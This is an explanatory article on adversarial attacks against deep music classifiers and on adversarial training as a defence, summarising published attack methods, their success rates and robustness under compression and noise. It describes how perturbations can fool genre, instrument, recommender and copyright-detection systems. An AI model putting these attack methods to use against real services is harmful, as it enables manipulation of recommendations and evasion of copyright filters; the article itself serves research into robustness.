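# Adversarial training of deep music classifiers: does retraining on perturbed examples make them more robust?

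## What are music classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training?

A music classifier is a model that assigns a recording one or more labels or ratings, such as a genre, the instruments playing, a mood or a tag like "female vocal". Recommendation and search systems use these labels to organise large catalogues. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the labels from annotated recordings. Like networks that recognise images, they are vulnerable to small changes in their input. Someone with access to a network's parameters can alter a recording so slightly that a listener barely notices, yet the network outputs the wrong label. The altered recording is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the best-known countermeasure, generates adversarial examples against the network while it is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. Most of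 the theory comes from work on images, and music has had much less attention than images or speech, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues note in *MAIA* (2025).

### From a recording to a label

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called a waveform, that gives the air pressure at each instant. Some classifiers use the waveform directly, but most use a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Prinz and Flexer (2020) describe a typical conversion in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*. Their program resamples the audio to 16,000 values a second, takes a frame of 2,048 values every 512 values, and splits each frame into frequencies with a Fourier transform. It then merges the frequencies into 100 bands on the mel scale, which has finer resolution at low frequencies than at high ones, roughly like human hearing. Finally,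 it converts the energies to a logarithmic (decibel) scale and standardises each band. The result, a log-mel spectrogram, has 100 rows and about 31 columns for every second of sound.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over this picture, and each filter responds to a local pattern. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps, and deeper layers combine the patterns over longer stretches of time and frequency. A final layer outputs one score per label. Designers sometimes shape the filters to suit music. In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015), Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen made their first-layer filters 400 frequency bins tall and only four frames wide, because the harmonics of a single note spread over much of the spectrum. Their network covers 2.35 seconds at a time. Songs are longer than that, so researchers usually run the network on many windows and average the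 scores.

Damböck, Vogl and Knees (2022) trained five kinds of CNN on five kinds of input in *On the Impact and Interplay of Input Representations and Network Architectures*, and got the best overall results from a plain spectrogram without mel bands. They note that transformers, a more complex type of network, had by then outperformed plain CNNs at tagging.

The most important property of this chain for adversarial examples is that every step is differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a tiny change in any input value would change the final score. Prinz and Flexer put the spectrogram conversion inside the network software so that this calculation runs all the way back to the waveform.

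Music classifiers differ in what they output. In genre classification, each recording has one correct label, and the network's genre scores add up to one, so raising one score lowers the others. Music tagging is a multi-label task, meaning a track can be "rock", "guitar" and "fast" at once, and the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each tag. In emotion rating, the network predicts numbers on a scale. The model that Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* predicts eight ratings, including tension, anger and tenderness, for film soundtrack excerpts. In all three cases, training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers.

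### Datasets and scores

Four collections come up repeatedly. Kereliuk and colleagues used the first two in the table, and Won, Ferraro and colleagues compared tagging networks on the other two in *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models* (2020).

| Dataset | Recordings | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| GTZAN | 1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds | one of 10 genres, 100 excerpts each |
| Latin Music Database | 3,229 full tracks | one of 10 genres, unevenly filled |
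| MagnaTagATune | about 25,900 clips of about 30 seconds | usually the 50 most frequent tags |
| MTG-Jamendo | about 55,700 full tracks | usually the 50 most frequent tags |

Accuracy, the share of recordings that the model labels correctly, is the natural score when each recording has a single label. Random guessing gets 10% on GTZAN. Accuracy is a poor measure for tagging, because a model that never predicts a rare tag is still right about that tag nearly all the time. Researchers therefore score how well the model ranks tracks for each tag. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen track with the tag scores higher than a randomly chosen track without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision, which some papers report as PR-AUC, is calculated by going down the ranked list, taking the share of tracks so far that have the tag each time a track with the tag appears,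 and averaging those shares.

A model's ROC-AUC and average precision can differ greatly. Suppose 100 tracks out of 10,000 have a tag, and a model ranks 500 untagged tracks above all of them. Its ROC-AUC is about 0.95, which looks excellent, but its average precision is about 0.09, and a user browsing the top of the list would find no tracks with the tag. Won and colleagues report both scores for this reason. Their best network on MagnaTagATune reached 0.913 in ROC-AUC and 0.461 in PR-AUC, averaged over the 50 tags. Emotion ratings need other measures, and Hoedt and colleagues used the mean absolute error and the correlation between predicted and true ratings.

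Any of these scores measures clean performance when computed on unaltered test recordings, and robust performance when computed on test recordings that an attacker has altered within a stated limit.

### Adversarial examples and their size

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model answer wrongly. If x is the recording and δ the perturbation, the adversarial example is x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one, such as "accordion" for a gong. Most attacks on music so far have been white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients.

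"Robust" has no clear meaning unless "small" is defined. The usual definition is a perturbation budget, ε, which limits the size of δ under a stated rule. Under the maximum-norm rule, no single input value may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean rule, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. The budget depends on the units of the input, so ε = 0.001 is a different size of change for waveform samples between −1 and 1 than for the cells of a standardised spectrogram. Values of ε from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

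Audio researchers mostly report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as well, which sets the strength of the music against the strength of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. The perturbation has 1% of the music's norm at 40 dB, 10% at 20 dB, and the same norm as the music at 0 dB. Kereliuk and colleagues chose the lowest SNR they would accept and used the formula to calculate the perturbation budget.

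With a maximum-norm budget, the SNR depends on how loud the recording is. If an attack changes every sample by exactly ε, the SNR is 20 log₁₀(r/ε), where r is the music's root-mean-square level. For ε = 0.001, a recording with r = 0.1 has an SNR of 40 dB, and a quieter one with r = 0.01 has an SNR of 20 dB. The same budget can therefore be nearly inaudible in a rock track but clearly audible in a soft piano solo.

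As a rough guide, *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2022) describes perturbations above 40 dB as hardly perceptible. Between 40 and 20 dB, listeners can hear them, at least when compared with the original, but the song keeps its character. Below 20 dB, they become obvious or disruptive.

These bands are a rule of thumb, and there is evidence that SNR is a poor guide to how similar two clips sound. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate how similar perturbed clips sounded to the originals, over 18,000 pairs. The rank correlation between SNR and the ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the best of the existing automatic measures reached only 0.35. These correlations are low partly because the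 perturbations included pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%. A slightly slowed copy sounds much like the original but differs from it at almost every sample, so its SNR is very low. SNR is probably a better guide for the faint added noise that most attacks produce, though it still ignores masking, the way loud sounds hide softer ones at nearby frequencies.

### Why a small change can move the output far

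Random noise of the same strength does little harm, because the direction of the change matters far more than its size. When Prinz and Flexer added white noise at about 42 dB to their test sounds, the accuracy of their instrument classifier fell from 0.835 to 0.79, whereas calculated perturbations of similar strength reduced it to about 0.2 or lower.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, every change increases the sum, which rises by εmn in total. Prinz and Flexer's network takes windows of 100 bands by 116 columns, or 11,600 inputs. For a linear unit with that many inputs, ε = 0.01, a hundredth of a standard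 deviation in each cell, raises the sum by 116m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n, which here gives about 1.1m.

A deep network is not a single linear unit, and researchers dispute how far the explanation applies to it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to hold. Networks built from the usual rectified units consist of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie on the same piece. The network also crossed from one piece to another more often along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This undercuts the strict version of the linear account, but an attacker can still coordinate many small changes across a high-dimensional input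 such as audio.

### Finding the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

To line the changes up, an attacker uses the gradient to find which direction to change each input value. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

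The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every input value changes by exactly ε. For a linear model, this is the worst possible perturbation with a maximum norm of at most ε. For a deep network it is only a guess, because the gradient can change direction within a distance ε of x.

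Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = clip_ε(δₖ + η · sign(∇ L(f(x + δₖ), y)))

The step size is η, and "clip" sets any value outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest limit. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Hoedt and colleagues adapted to emotion ratings, is nearly the same but starts from zero. The extra steps matter a good deal on audio. Against Prinz and Flexer's classifier, FGSM needed perturbations stronger than the music to fool about as many examples as PGD did at 40 dB.

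Attacking the spectrogram is also difficult because neighbouring frames overlap. Their values depend on one another, so most arbitrary edits produce a spectrogram that no sound could have. Kereliuk and colleagues dealt with this by converting each edited spectrogram back into a waveform and recomputing the spectrogram from that. Attacks that work directly on the waveform avoid the problem.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

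Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training recordings small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum in the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of a recording x with label y that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data (E stands for the average). In practice the two steps alternate, so the program attacks the current network, updates the parameters on the results, and then runs a new attack on the updated network. Training recipes differ mainly in how strong the attack is and how many clean recordings they mix in. Hoedt and colleagues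 state the same objective for music emotion, with squared rating error as the loss.

If the worst-case loss for a recording is small, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the budget. It also depends on the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest, and the team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. This is good experimental support for PGD on images, but not a proof.

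Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a network that reads handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of the perturbed digits. Adversarial training cut this error to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more, which fits the argument that the direction of a perturbation matters. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reached over 89% accuracy on attacked digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

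Two other techniques have similar names, but neither trains a classifier on worst-case changes to its input. A generative adversarial network (GAN), usually used to generate data, trains a generator to imitate real data and a second network, the discriminator, to tell the imitations from real data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs also writes this as a minimum over a maximum, but the maximum is over the discriminator's parameters. Domain-adversarial training, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), adds a side classifier that tries to recognise which domain an input comes from. A reversed gradient then pushes the main network towards features that reveal as little as possible about the domain. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) applies the idea to speech synthesis. GANs can also be used to attack classifiers. In *MAIA*, Liu and colleagues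 used one to rewrite short passages of a song so that a classifier fails.

### Why it matters for music

Adversarial examples matter partly because people could use them to manipulate music services. The Austrian radio station FM4 ran a site, the Soundpark, where musicians could upload their songs, and its recommender compared songs by their sound. Hoedt and colleagues, in their recommender study, point out that an artist could upload a subtly altered version of a song to have it recommended more often. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019) that copyright filters are open to the same kind of abuse. Uploaded files reach such systems directly, without passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone that might spoil the perturbation. Adversarial training cannot help every such system. The Soundpark recommender, for example, compared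 fixed statistics of the audio and had no learned parameters to retrain.

Prinz and Flexer doubt that adversarial attacks are usually a security threat in music research. They use the attacks to test validity, meaning whether an experiment measures what its designers intended. An instrument classifier, for example, should recognise instruments in general. If its label flips after a change that leaves the instrument perfectly recognisable, the classifier must be relying on something other than the instrument.

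Kereliuk and colleagues call such a system a "horse", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from the people around him. They worried about GTZAN because its 100 pop excerpts come from only four artists, so a model can do well on "pop" by recognising the artists. When they removed duplicate and damaged files and kept each artist's music entirely in either the training or the test data, the accuracy of one of their systems dropped from 81% to 49% without any attack.

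Platforms and researchers care about robustness for different reasons, so they need different evidence. A platform wants a classifier that stays accurate on whatever people upload, while a researcher wants one that bases its labels on the music. Robustness to small perturbations is at best indirect evidence that a classifier does this, since a model that recognises pop by recognising four singers could pass every test that uses such perturbations.

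## How easily are music classifiers fooled?

An attacker who has a music classifier's parameters can make it mislabel most recordings with changes that a listener barely notices. Attacks succeed less often without the parameters, and simple processing such as added noise undoes many of the faintest perturbations. Even before anyone attacked a music network through its gradients, Bob Sturm could sharply lower or raise a genre classifier's score with audible filtering that left the genre clear, as Prinz and Flexer recount. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues showed in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* that filters chosen by an attack still fool current instrument classifiers.

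### The 2015 attack on genre classifiers

Kereliuk and colleagues attacked the spectrogram. Their program starts from a song's spectrogram and a target label, say reggae, and repeats four steps up to 100 times:

1. It takes a small gradient step that lowers the loss for the target label, and sets any negative magnitudes to zero.
2. It turns the edited spectrogram into sound and computes a new spectrogram from that sound.
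3. It compares the new spectrogram with the original and, if the change exceeds the budget, scales the change down to fit.
4. It checks the network's average confidence in the target label over the whole song, and stops once this passes a chosen threshold.

The conversion into sound and back comes from the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard way to find a sound that matches a given spectrogram. The spectrograms record each frequency's strength but not its phase (the point a wave has reached in its cycle), so the program uses the phase of the original recording. Where edits to overlapping frames conflict, the conversion produces a compromise. The algorithm normally repeats the conversion many times, but Kereliuk and colleagues found that one pass per round was enough.

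In the GTZAN system, a network processed 46-millisecond frames, and a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, chose the genre from the network's internal activations. The attack used only the network's gradients, with no information about the forest. For each test excerpt, the program picked one of the ten genres at random and altered the excerpt to push it towards that genre, aiming for a confidence of 0.9 and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of at least 15 dB. The random target is the true genre one time in ten, so a perfect attack would leave the accuracy at 0.10. The attack reduced accuracy from 0.49 to about 0.12, with an average SNR of 23 dB.

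A convolutional network trained on the Latin Music Database was harder to fool. The same attack cut its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.41, at an average of about 16 dB. When the team lowered the confidence threshold to 0.5 and in effect removed the limit on perturbation size, accuracy fell to 0.28 at about 11 dB, where the perturbation is plainly audible. The network's greater robustness may come from analysing longer stretches instead of single frames, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. Adding adversarial examples to the training data made little or no difference.

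The team also took ten recordings, seven of them with a horse in the title, and tried to get each one classified as every GTZAN genre. They succeeded every time against the frame-based system, at an average of 34.5 dB for a confidence of at least 0.5 and 26.8 dB for at least 0.9. The Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" was classified as disco at 40 dB, or at 25 dB with the higher confidence. On average across the recordings, reaching the higher confidence took a perturbation about 2.4 times as large.

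Kereliuk and colleagues describe the perturbations as "certainly perceptible", unlike those found for images, but very minor. The pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same. In one example, the finale of Mozart's Symphony No. 39 was labelled as reggae after being perturbed at 21 dB, and its spectrum differed noticeably from the original only at high frequencies.

### Waveform attacks on an instrument classifier

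Prinz and Flexer worked directly on the waveform. They used 799 short clips of single instruments and singing voices in 12 classes, and kept 200 for the attacks. Such clips are harder to attack in one respect, because there is little other sound to hide the added noise.

Alongside FGSM and PGD they adapted an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had designed for speech recognition. This attack, C&W for short, has no fixed size to fill. It looks for a perturbation that is small and effective at once by minimising a sum:

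‖δ‖² + α · L(f(x + δ), t)

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and α sets the trade-off between fooling the classifier and keeping the perturbation small. A "multi-scale" version replaces the squared norm with the difference between the spectrograms of the original and altered sounds, computed at six window lengths. For each attack, Prinz and Flexer searched many settings and, among those that fooled the classifier on at least 150 (or at least 180) of the 200 clips, kept the one with the highest average SNR.

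| Attack | Accuracy, at least 150 clips fooled | Average SNR | Accuracy, at least 180 clips fooled | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.250 | −7.7 dB | 0.130 (179 clips) | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 0.171 | 40.1 dB | 0.026 | 16.5 dB |
| C&W | 0.201 | 44.2 dB | 0.094 | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale C&W | 0.167 | 43.8 dB | 0.024 | 39.5 dB |

Accuracy on the unaltered clips was 0.835, and always answering "gong" would score 0.125. Multi-scale C&W pushed accuracy well below 0.125 with changes that most listeners would struggle to hear. PGD matched it only with a much louder perturbation. It has no term that rewards a smaller change, so it uses as much perturbation as its limit allows.

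The classifier's average confidence was 0.93 on unaltered clips but 0.44 to 0.55 on clips that PGD and the C&W attacks had altered quietly, at about 40 dB, because the attacks stopped as soon as the label changed. An attacker could choose almost any wrong label. "Accordion" was one of the hardest targets, yet C&W made the classifier apply it to all but four of the clips tried, at an average of about 37 dB. Those four were clips of gongs and male singers.

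The classifier learned from only 599 clips, and Prinz and Flexer tuned it on the same 200 clips they attacked. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, repeated the experiment with separate tuning and test clips and got very similar results. They also used C&W on the FM4 Soundpark recommender, which suggests the five most similar songs for each track. Its similarity measure places a few "hub" songs close to very many others, so it recommends them very often. The attack pushed songs' statistics towards those of the nearest hub and turned 6,381 of the 15,750 songs into new hubs, at an average of about 39 dB. Each new hub appeared in about 48 recommendation lists on average, compared with five for a typical song.

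All the classifiers above choose a single label. Someone attacking a tagging system might want to add or remove one tag without changing the others, which takes more precision. The closest evidence comes from sound event detection, where several sounds can be present at once. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025), a targeted attack succeeded in 81.8% of attempts on an older recurrent network. A newer detector, ATST-SED, recognizes sounds better but was more susceptible, apparently because it separates events more cleanly, which lets an attacker alter one of them precisely.

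### Rewriting a passage of the music

An attacker can replace short passages of a song with newly generated music instead of adding noise. Liu and colleagues call this the music adversarial inpainting attack (MAIA). They used it against CoverHunter, a system that finds cover versions of a song, and a genre classifier on the GTZAN dataset.

The program first finds the passages that most affect the model's answer. With access to the model's parameters, it uses Grad-CAM, which identifies the regions of the spectrogram that raise a label's score. It then cuts out those regions and fills the gaps using GACELA, a generative network that reconstructs missing music from the surrounding sound. For up to ten rounds, it alternates between a gradient step that makes the passage more misleading and another pass through GACELA, which keeps the passage consistent with its surroundings.

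In a study by Liu and colleagues, an attack lowered genre accuracy from 0.828 to 0.466, compared with 0.512 under C&W and 0.551 under PGD. For cover songs, mean average precision fell from 0.845 to 0.488. The reported success rates are much higher, at 93.5% for genres and 92.8% for cover songs, but they don't fit these scores. Liu and colleagues define success as the share of test recordings that the model gets wrong, so a rate of 93.5% would leave an accuracy of 0.065. By the accuracy figures, the number of correctly labelled songs fell by 44%. The genre success rate is also inconsistent within the paper, at 93.5% in the results table and 94.5% in the text.

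The modest drop in accuracy probably doesn't show that the genre classifier was robust. Liu and colleagues stopped every white-box attack after ten rounds, whereas Prinz and Flexer allowed up to 500. In separate work on perception, Liu and colleagues report that an undefended genre classifier with the same clean accuracy of 0.828 fell to 0.035 when they counted the worst result from several attacks.

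Liu and colleagues had 100 people rate how noticeable MAIA's changes were, from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceivable difference). MAIA averaged 3.8 for genres and 4.0 for cover songs, while PGD and C&W averaged 3.1 to 3.4. Listeners found the rewritten passages less noticeable than added noise, but an average of 4 means many still heard a difference.

### Attacking without the model's parameters

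Commercial services rarely publish their models, so an outsider must either develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers, or send altered recordings to the service and observe the results.

Adversarial examples can transfer even between networks that take different kinds of input. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), researchers attacked genre classifiers that read spectrograms, then rebuilt audio from the altered spectrograms at an SNR of about 20 dB. The rebuilt audio also fooled a network that took the raw waveform as input. However, the perturbations were fairly large, and some of the effect may have come from rebuilding the audio.

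MAIA also has a version that needs only the model's outputs. It silences half-second stretches of a song one at a time, measures how much each silence lowers the model's score for the correct label, and divides the most important stretch more finely. An evolutionary search then tries different fillings, with at most 1,000 queries to the model. This cut genre accuracy to 0.601, a clear drop but a smaller one than with access to the model's parameters.

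These studies mostly use conventional networks that researchers trained for the purpose. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested five publicly available genre models built from large pretrained audio networks, including Whisper and Wav2Vec2. Their tool, FreqReX, splits a 30-second clip into about 240,000 frequencies. It removes groups of frequencies, checking how the label changes, to find a small set that is enough by itself to produce the original label. It then changes the amplitudes of the most influential frequencies in that set, adding one frequency at a time, until the label flips.

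Altering up to 1,000 frequencies changed the label of 48% to 82% of correctly classified clips, depending on the model. Altering just one frequency was enough in 18% to 58% of these successful attacks, or roughly 9% to 46% of all the correctly classified clips. The 58% in the paper's abstract is for the most vulnerable of the five models and excludes clips on which the attack failed.

The FreqReX results also suggest why so little is needed. Between 0.1% and 2.2% of the frequencies in a classical excerpt were enough for the models to label it classical. When Kelly and Chockler added together all the sufficient sets for a genre, most models still usually gave that genre's label, although the result didn't sound like any kind of music.

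Saving the altered audio as an ordinary WAV file often erased the change, because these files store samples as integers and the values had to be rounded. The attack worked only when Kelly and Chockler passed the unrounded numbers straight to the model, which someone uploading a song to a streaming service normally can't do.

### Measuring what listeners hear

Most of the studies use SNR to show that their perturbations are quiet. SNR can be misleading, partly because it averages over the whole recording. Suppose one half of a track is 30 dB quieter than the other, and an attack adds steady noise at an overall SNR of 40 dB. The noise is about 43 dB below the loud half but only 13 dB below the quiet half, where it would be easy to hear. In Prinz and colleagues' recommender attack, perturbations at close to 40 dB were often inaudible, but some could be heard as high-frequency noise in the quieter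 passages.

A norm also doesn't account for masking, so a perturbation hidden by a nearby strong harmonic has the same norm as an equally strong one that is easy to hear in an empty frequency band.

Liu and colleagues measured this mismatch in the listening study behind their perceptual model. Besides collecting ratings, they ran 45,000 comparisons in which volunteers heard an original clip and two perturbed versions and chose the version that sounded closer to the original. Such comparisons are less sensitive than ratings to how each person uses a scale. SNR still had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the listeners' choices. Three measures engineers had developed for comparing speech or general audio scored 0.21 to 0.27. The best existing measure, at 0.44, compared the clips by the internal features of MERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of music.

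The team then trained a small transformer on top of MERT to give an original and its perturbed copy similar features, and to keep the features of different recordings apart. On test data, distances between these features had a correlation of 0.65 with the listeners' choices, compared with 0.55 for a simpler add-on trained with the same perturbations.

This is an improvement, but the test used generic perturbations, such as added noise and pitch shifts, rather than attacks on a network. The model had also trained on the same kinds of change, and during training it received the settings of each perturbation, which nobody has for an unknown attack. It is not yet known whether the model ranks actual adversarial examples equally well. For now, a listening test remains the best evidence that a change is inaudible, and few of the studies ran one.

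### Do attacks survive compression, resampling and noise?

Services compress music files and convert them to other sampling rates, so a file altered by an attacker rarely reaches a classifier unchanged. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, measured how often attacks survive this kind of processing. They processed adversarial examples made against five networks that recognise 41 kinds of sound, from keys jangling to instruments such as cello and clarinet, and checked whether each example kept its wrong label, returned to the correct one or changed to another wrong one. They also processed unattacked clips to find out how often the processing alone changed the label. The figures are percentages, averaged over the networks and, for the attacked clips, over four attacks.

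| Processing | Attack keeps its wrong label | Correct label returns | Another label | Unattacked clips that keep their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbps | 91.6 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 100 |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 83.7 | 15.7 | 0.6 | 99.9 |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 45.0 | 50.2 | 4.8 | 94.0 |
| Resampling to 20 kHz and back | 47.9 | 44.9 | 7.2 | 91.9 |
| Resampling to 16 kHz and back | 42.4 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
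| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 27.9 | 41.7 | 30.3 | 55.4 |
| White noise at 60 dB | 81.0 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 99.8 |
| White noise at 40 dB | 31.7 | 63.7 | 4.6 | 97.9 |
| White noise at 20 dB | 3.4 | 73.7 | 22.9 | 86.7 |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 4.1 | 67.1 | 28.8 | 82.9 |

MP3 compression at 128 kbps, a common quality for shared files, removed few of the attacks. White noise at 40 dB removed about two thirds and changed the label of only 2% of ordinary clips. Resampling to 20 kHz, which deletes everything above 10 kHz, restored the correct label for about 97% of the attacked clips when the network took raw audio, but only about 72% when the same architecture took a mel spectrogram. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the raw-audio network relied more on high frequencies, which the mel scale represents coarsely.

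These attacks were very faint, with average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB, so noise at 40 dB was several times stronger than the perturbation it disrupted. Subramanian and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the perturbation much louder and still keep it hard to hear. They also note that speech recognition researchers already simulate real-world distortion while creating an attack, so that the attack withstands it. The larger perturbations of 2015 seem to have been harder to disrupt. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen report in *Deep Learning, Audio Adversaries, and Music Content Analysis* (2015) that simple filtering of the input did not neutralise their attack.

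More recently, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that try to tell synthetic singing from real singing. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, they built perturbations on their own substitute detectors, without access to the ones they were trying to fool. Their attack succeeded more often than earlier transfer methods and remained effective under the defences they tried.

Processing also has drawbacks for honest users. In the table above, noise at 20 dB stopped nearly every attack but changed the label of 13% of the ordinary clips. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that smoothing and added noise weakened perturbations that disguise a speaker's identity, but the cleaned speech scored lower than the attacked speech on a standard quality measure.

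## How are perturbed examples built into training?

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. Each update changes the network, so a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore generated new adversarial examples throughout training, even though generating them once in advance would take less computation. Most later methods do the same. They differ in where they apply the perturbation, how large it may be, how thoroughly they search for it and what they do with the clean recordings.

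### One training step

Training works through the data in batches, which are small groups of recordings. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With a maximum-norm budget ε, one step of adversarial training runs like this:

1. Take a batch of recordings x with their correct labels y, and set the perturbation δ to zero or to a random point inside the budget.
2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input.
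3. Take one PGD step: move δ by η · sign(g) and project it back into the budget by clipping. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are done.
4. Hold δ fixed, run the network on x + δ, compute the gradient with respect to the parameters θ, and update them to lower the loss: θ ← θ − μ · ∇θ L(f(x + δ), y), where μ is the learning rate.

With k = 1, a zero start and η = ε, the attack is FGSM.

Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem about functions defined as a maximum. It implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, so an update on x + δ lowers the worst-case loss. This holds only if δ is the worst perturbation and the loss is smooth. Attacks find δ only approximately, and networks with rectified units are not smooth,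 so for real networks the theorem gives good reason to expect progress but does not guarantee it.

### A worked example with one tag

Take a tagger with a single tag, say "guitar", and four input values. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). It assigns the tag if p is above 0.5, which means that s is above zero. Let

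x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4), w = (2, −1, 3, −2), correct label 1.

The score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.3 and the probability is 0.574, so the tagger correctly finds a guitar.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − p) · w, so its signs are the opposite of the weights' signs. FGSM with ε = 0.05 lowers the first and third inputs and raises the other two, which gives x + δ = (0.45, 0.25, 0.05, 0.45). Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of the input's weight. The total drop is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The score falls to −0.1 and the probability to 0.475, so the classifier no longer assigns the tag.

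The program makes one update with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient with respect to the weights w is −(1 − p) times the input, so the update adds 0.1(1 − p) times the input to w. The table compares an update on the perturbed input with one on the clean input. The worst-case score is the clean score minus ε‖w‖₁.

| | Clean score | ‖w‖₁ | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.300 | 8.00 | −0.100 |
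| After one update on the perturbed input | 0.324 | 7.99 | −0.075 |
| After one update on the clean input | 0.320 | 8.00 | −0.080 |

Both updates raise the clean score, but only the adversarial one also pulls every weight slightly towards zero, because it adds a multiple of the perturbed input, x − ε · sign(w), to w. By Danskin's theorem, this perturbed input is also the gradient of the worst-case score with respect to w. If the program repeats one kind of update, the worst-case score becomes positive at the fifth adversarial update or the sixth clean one. The difference is small because there are only four inputs. The extra pull on ‖w‖₁ is proportional to εn, where n is the number of inputs, and a spectrogram has thousands.

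Goodfellow and colleagues worked out this case in general. For a linear model and a recording that has the tag, adversarial training minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)),

where b is a constant offset. This resembles weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. In adversarial training, however, the penalty sits inside the logarithm and fades once the model classifies a recording confidently enough, whereas ordinary weight decay never stops pulling. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that if a model is too simple for its task, adversarial training only makes the underfitting worse.

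### Perturbing the waveform or the spectrogram

Adversarial training can perturb either the waveform or the log-mel spectrogram made from it. Perturbing the waveform requires backpropagating the gradient through the conversion, as Prinz and Flexer did. In their classifier, each audio sample belongs to four overlapping frames, so its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all four. Perturbing the waveform always produces a change that a real sound can have.

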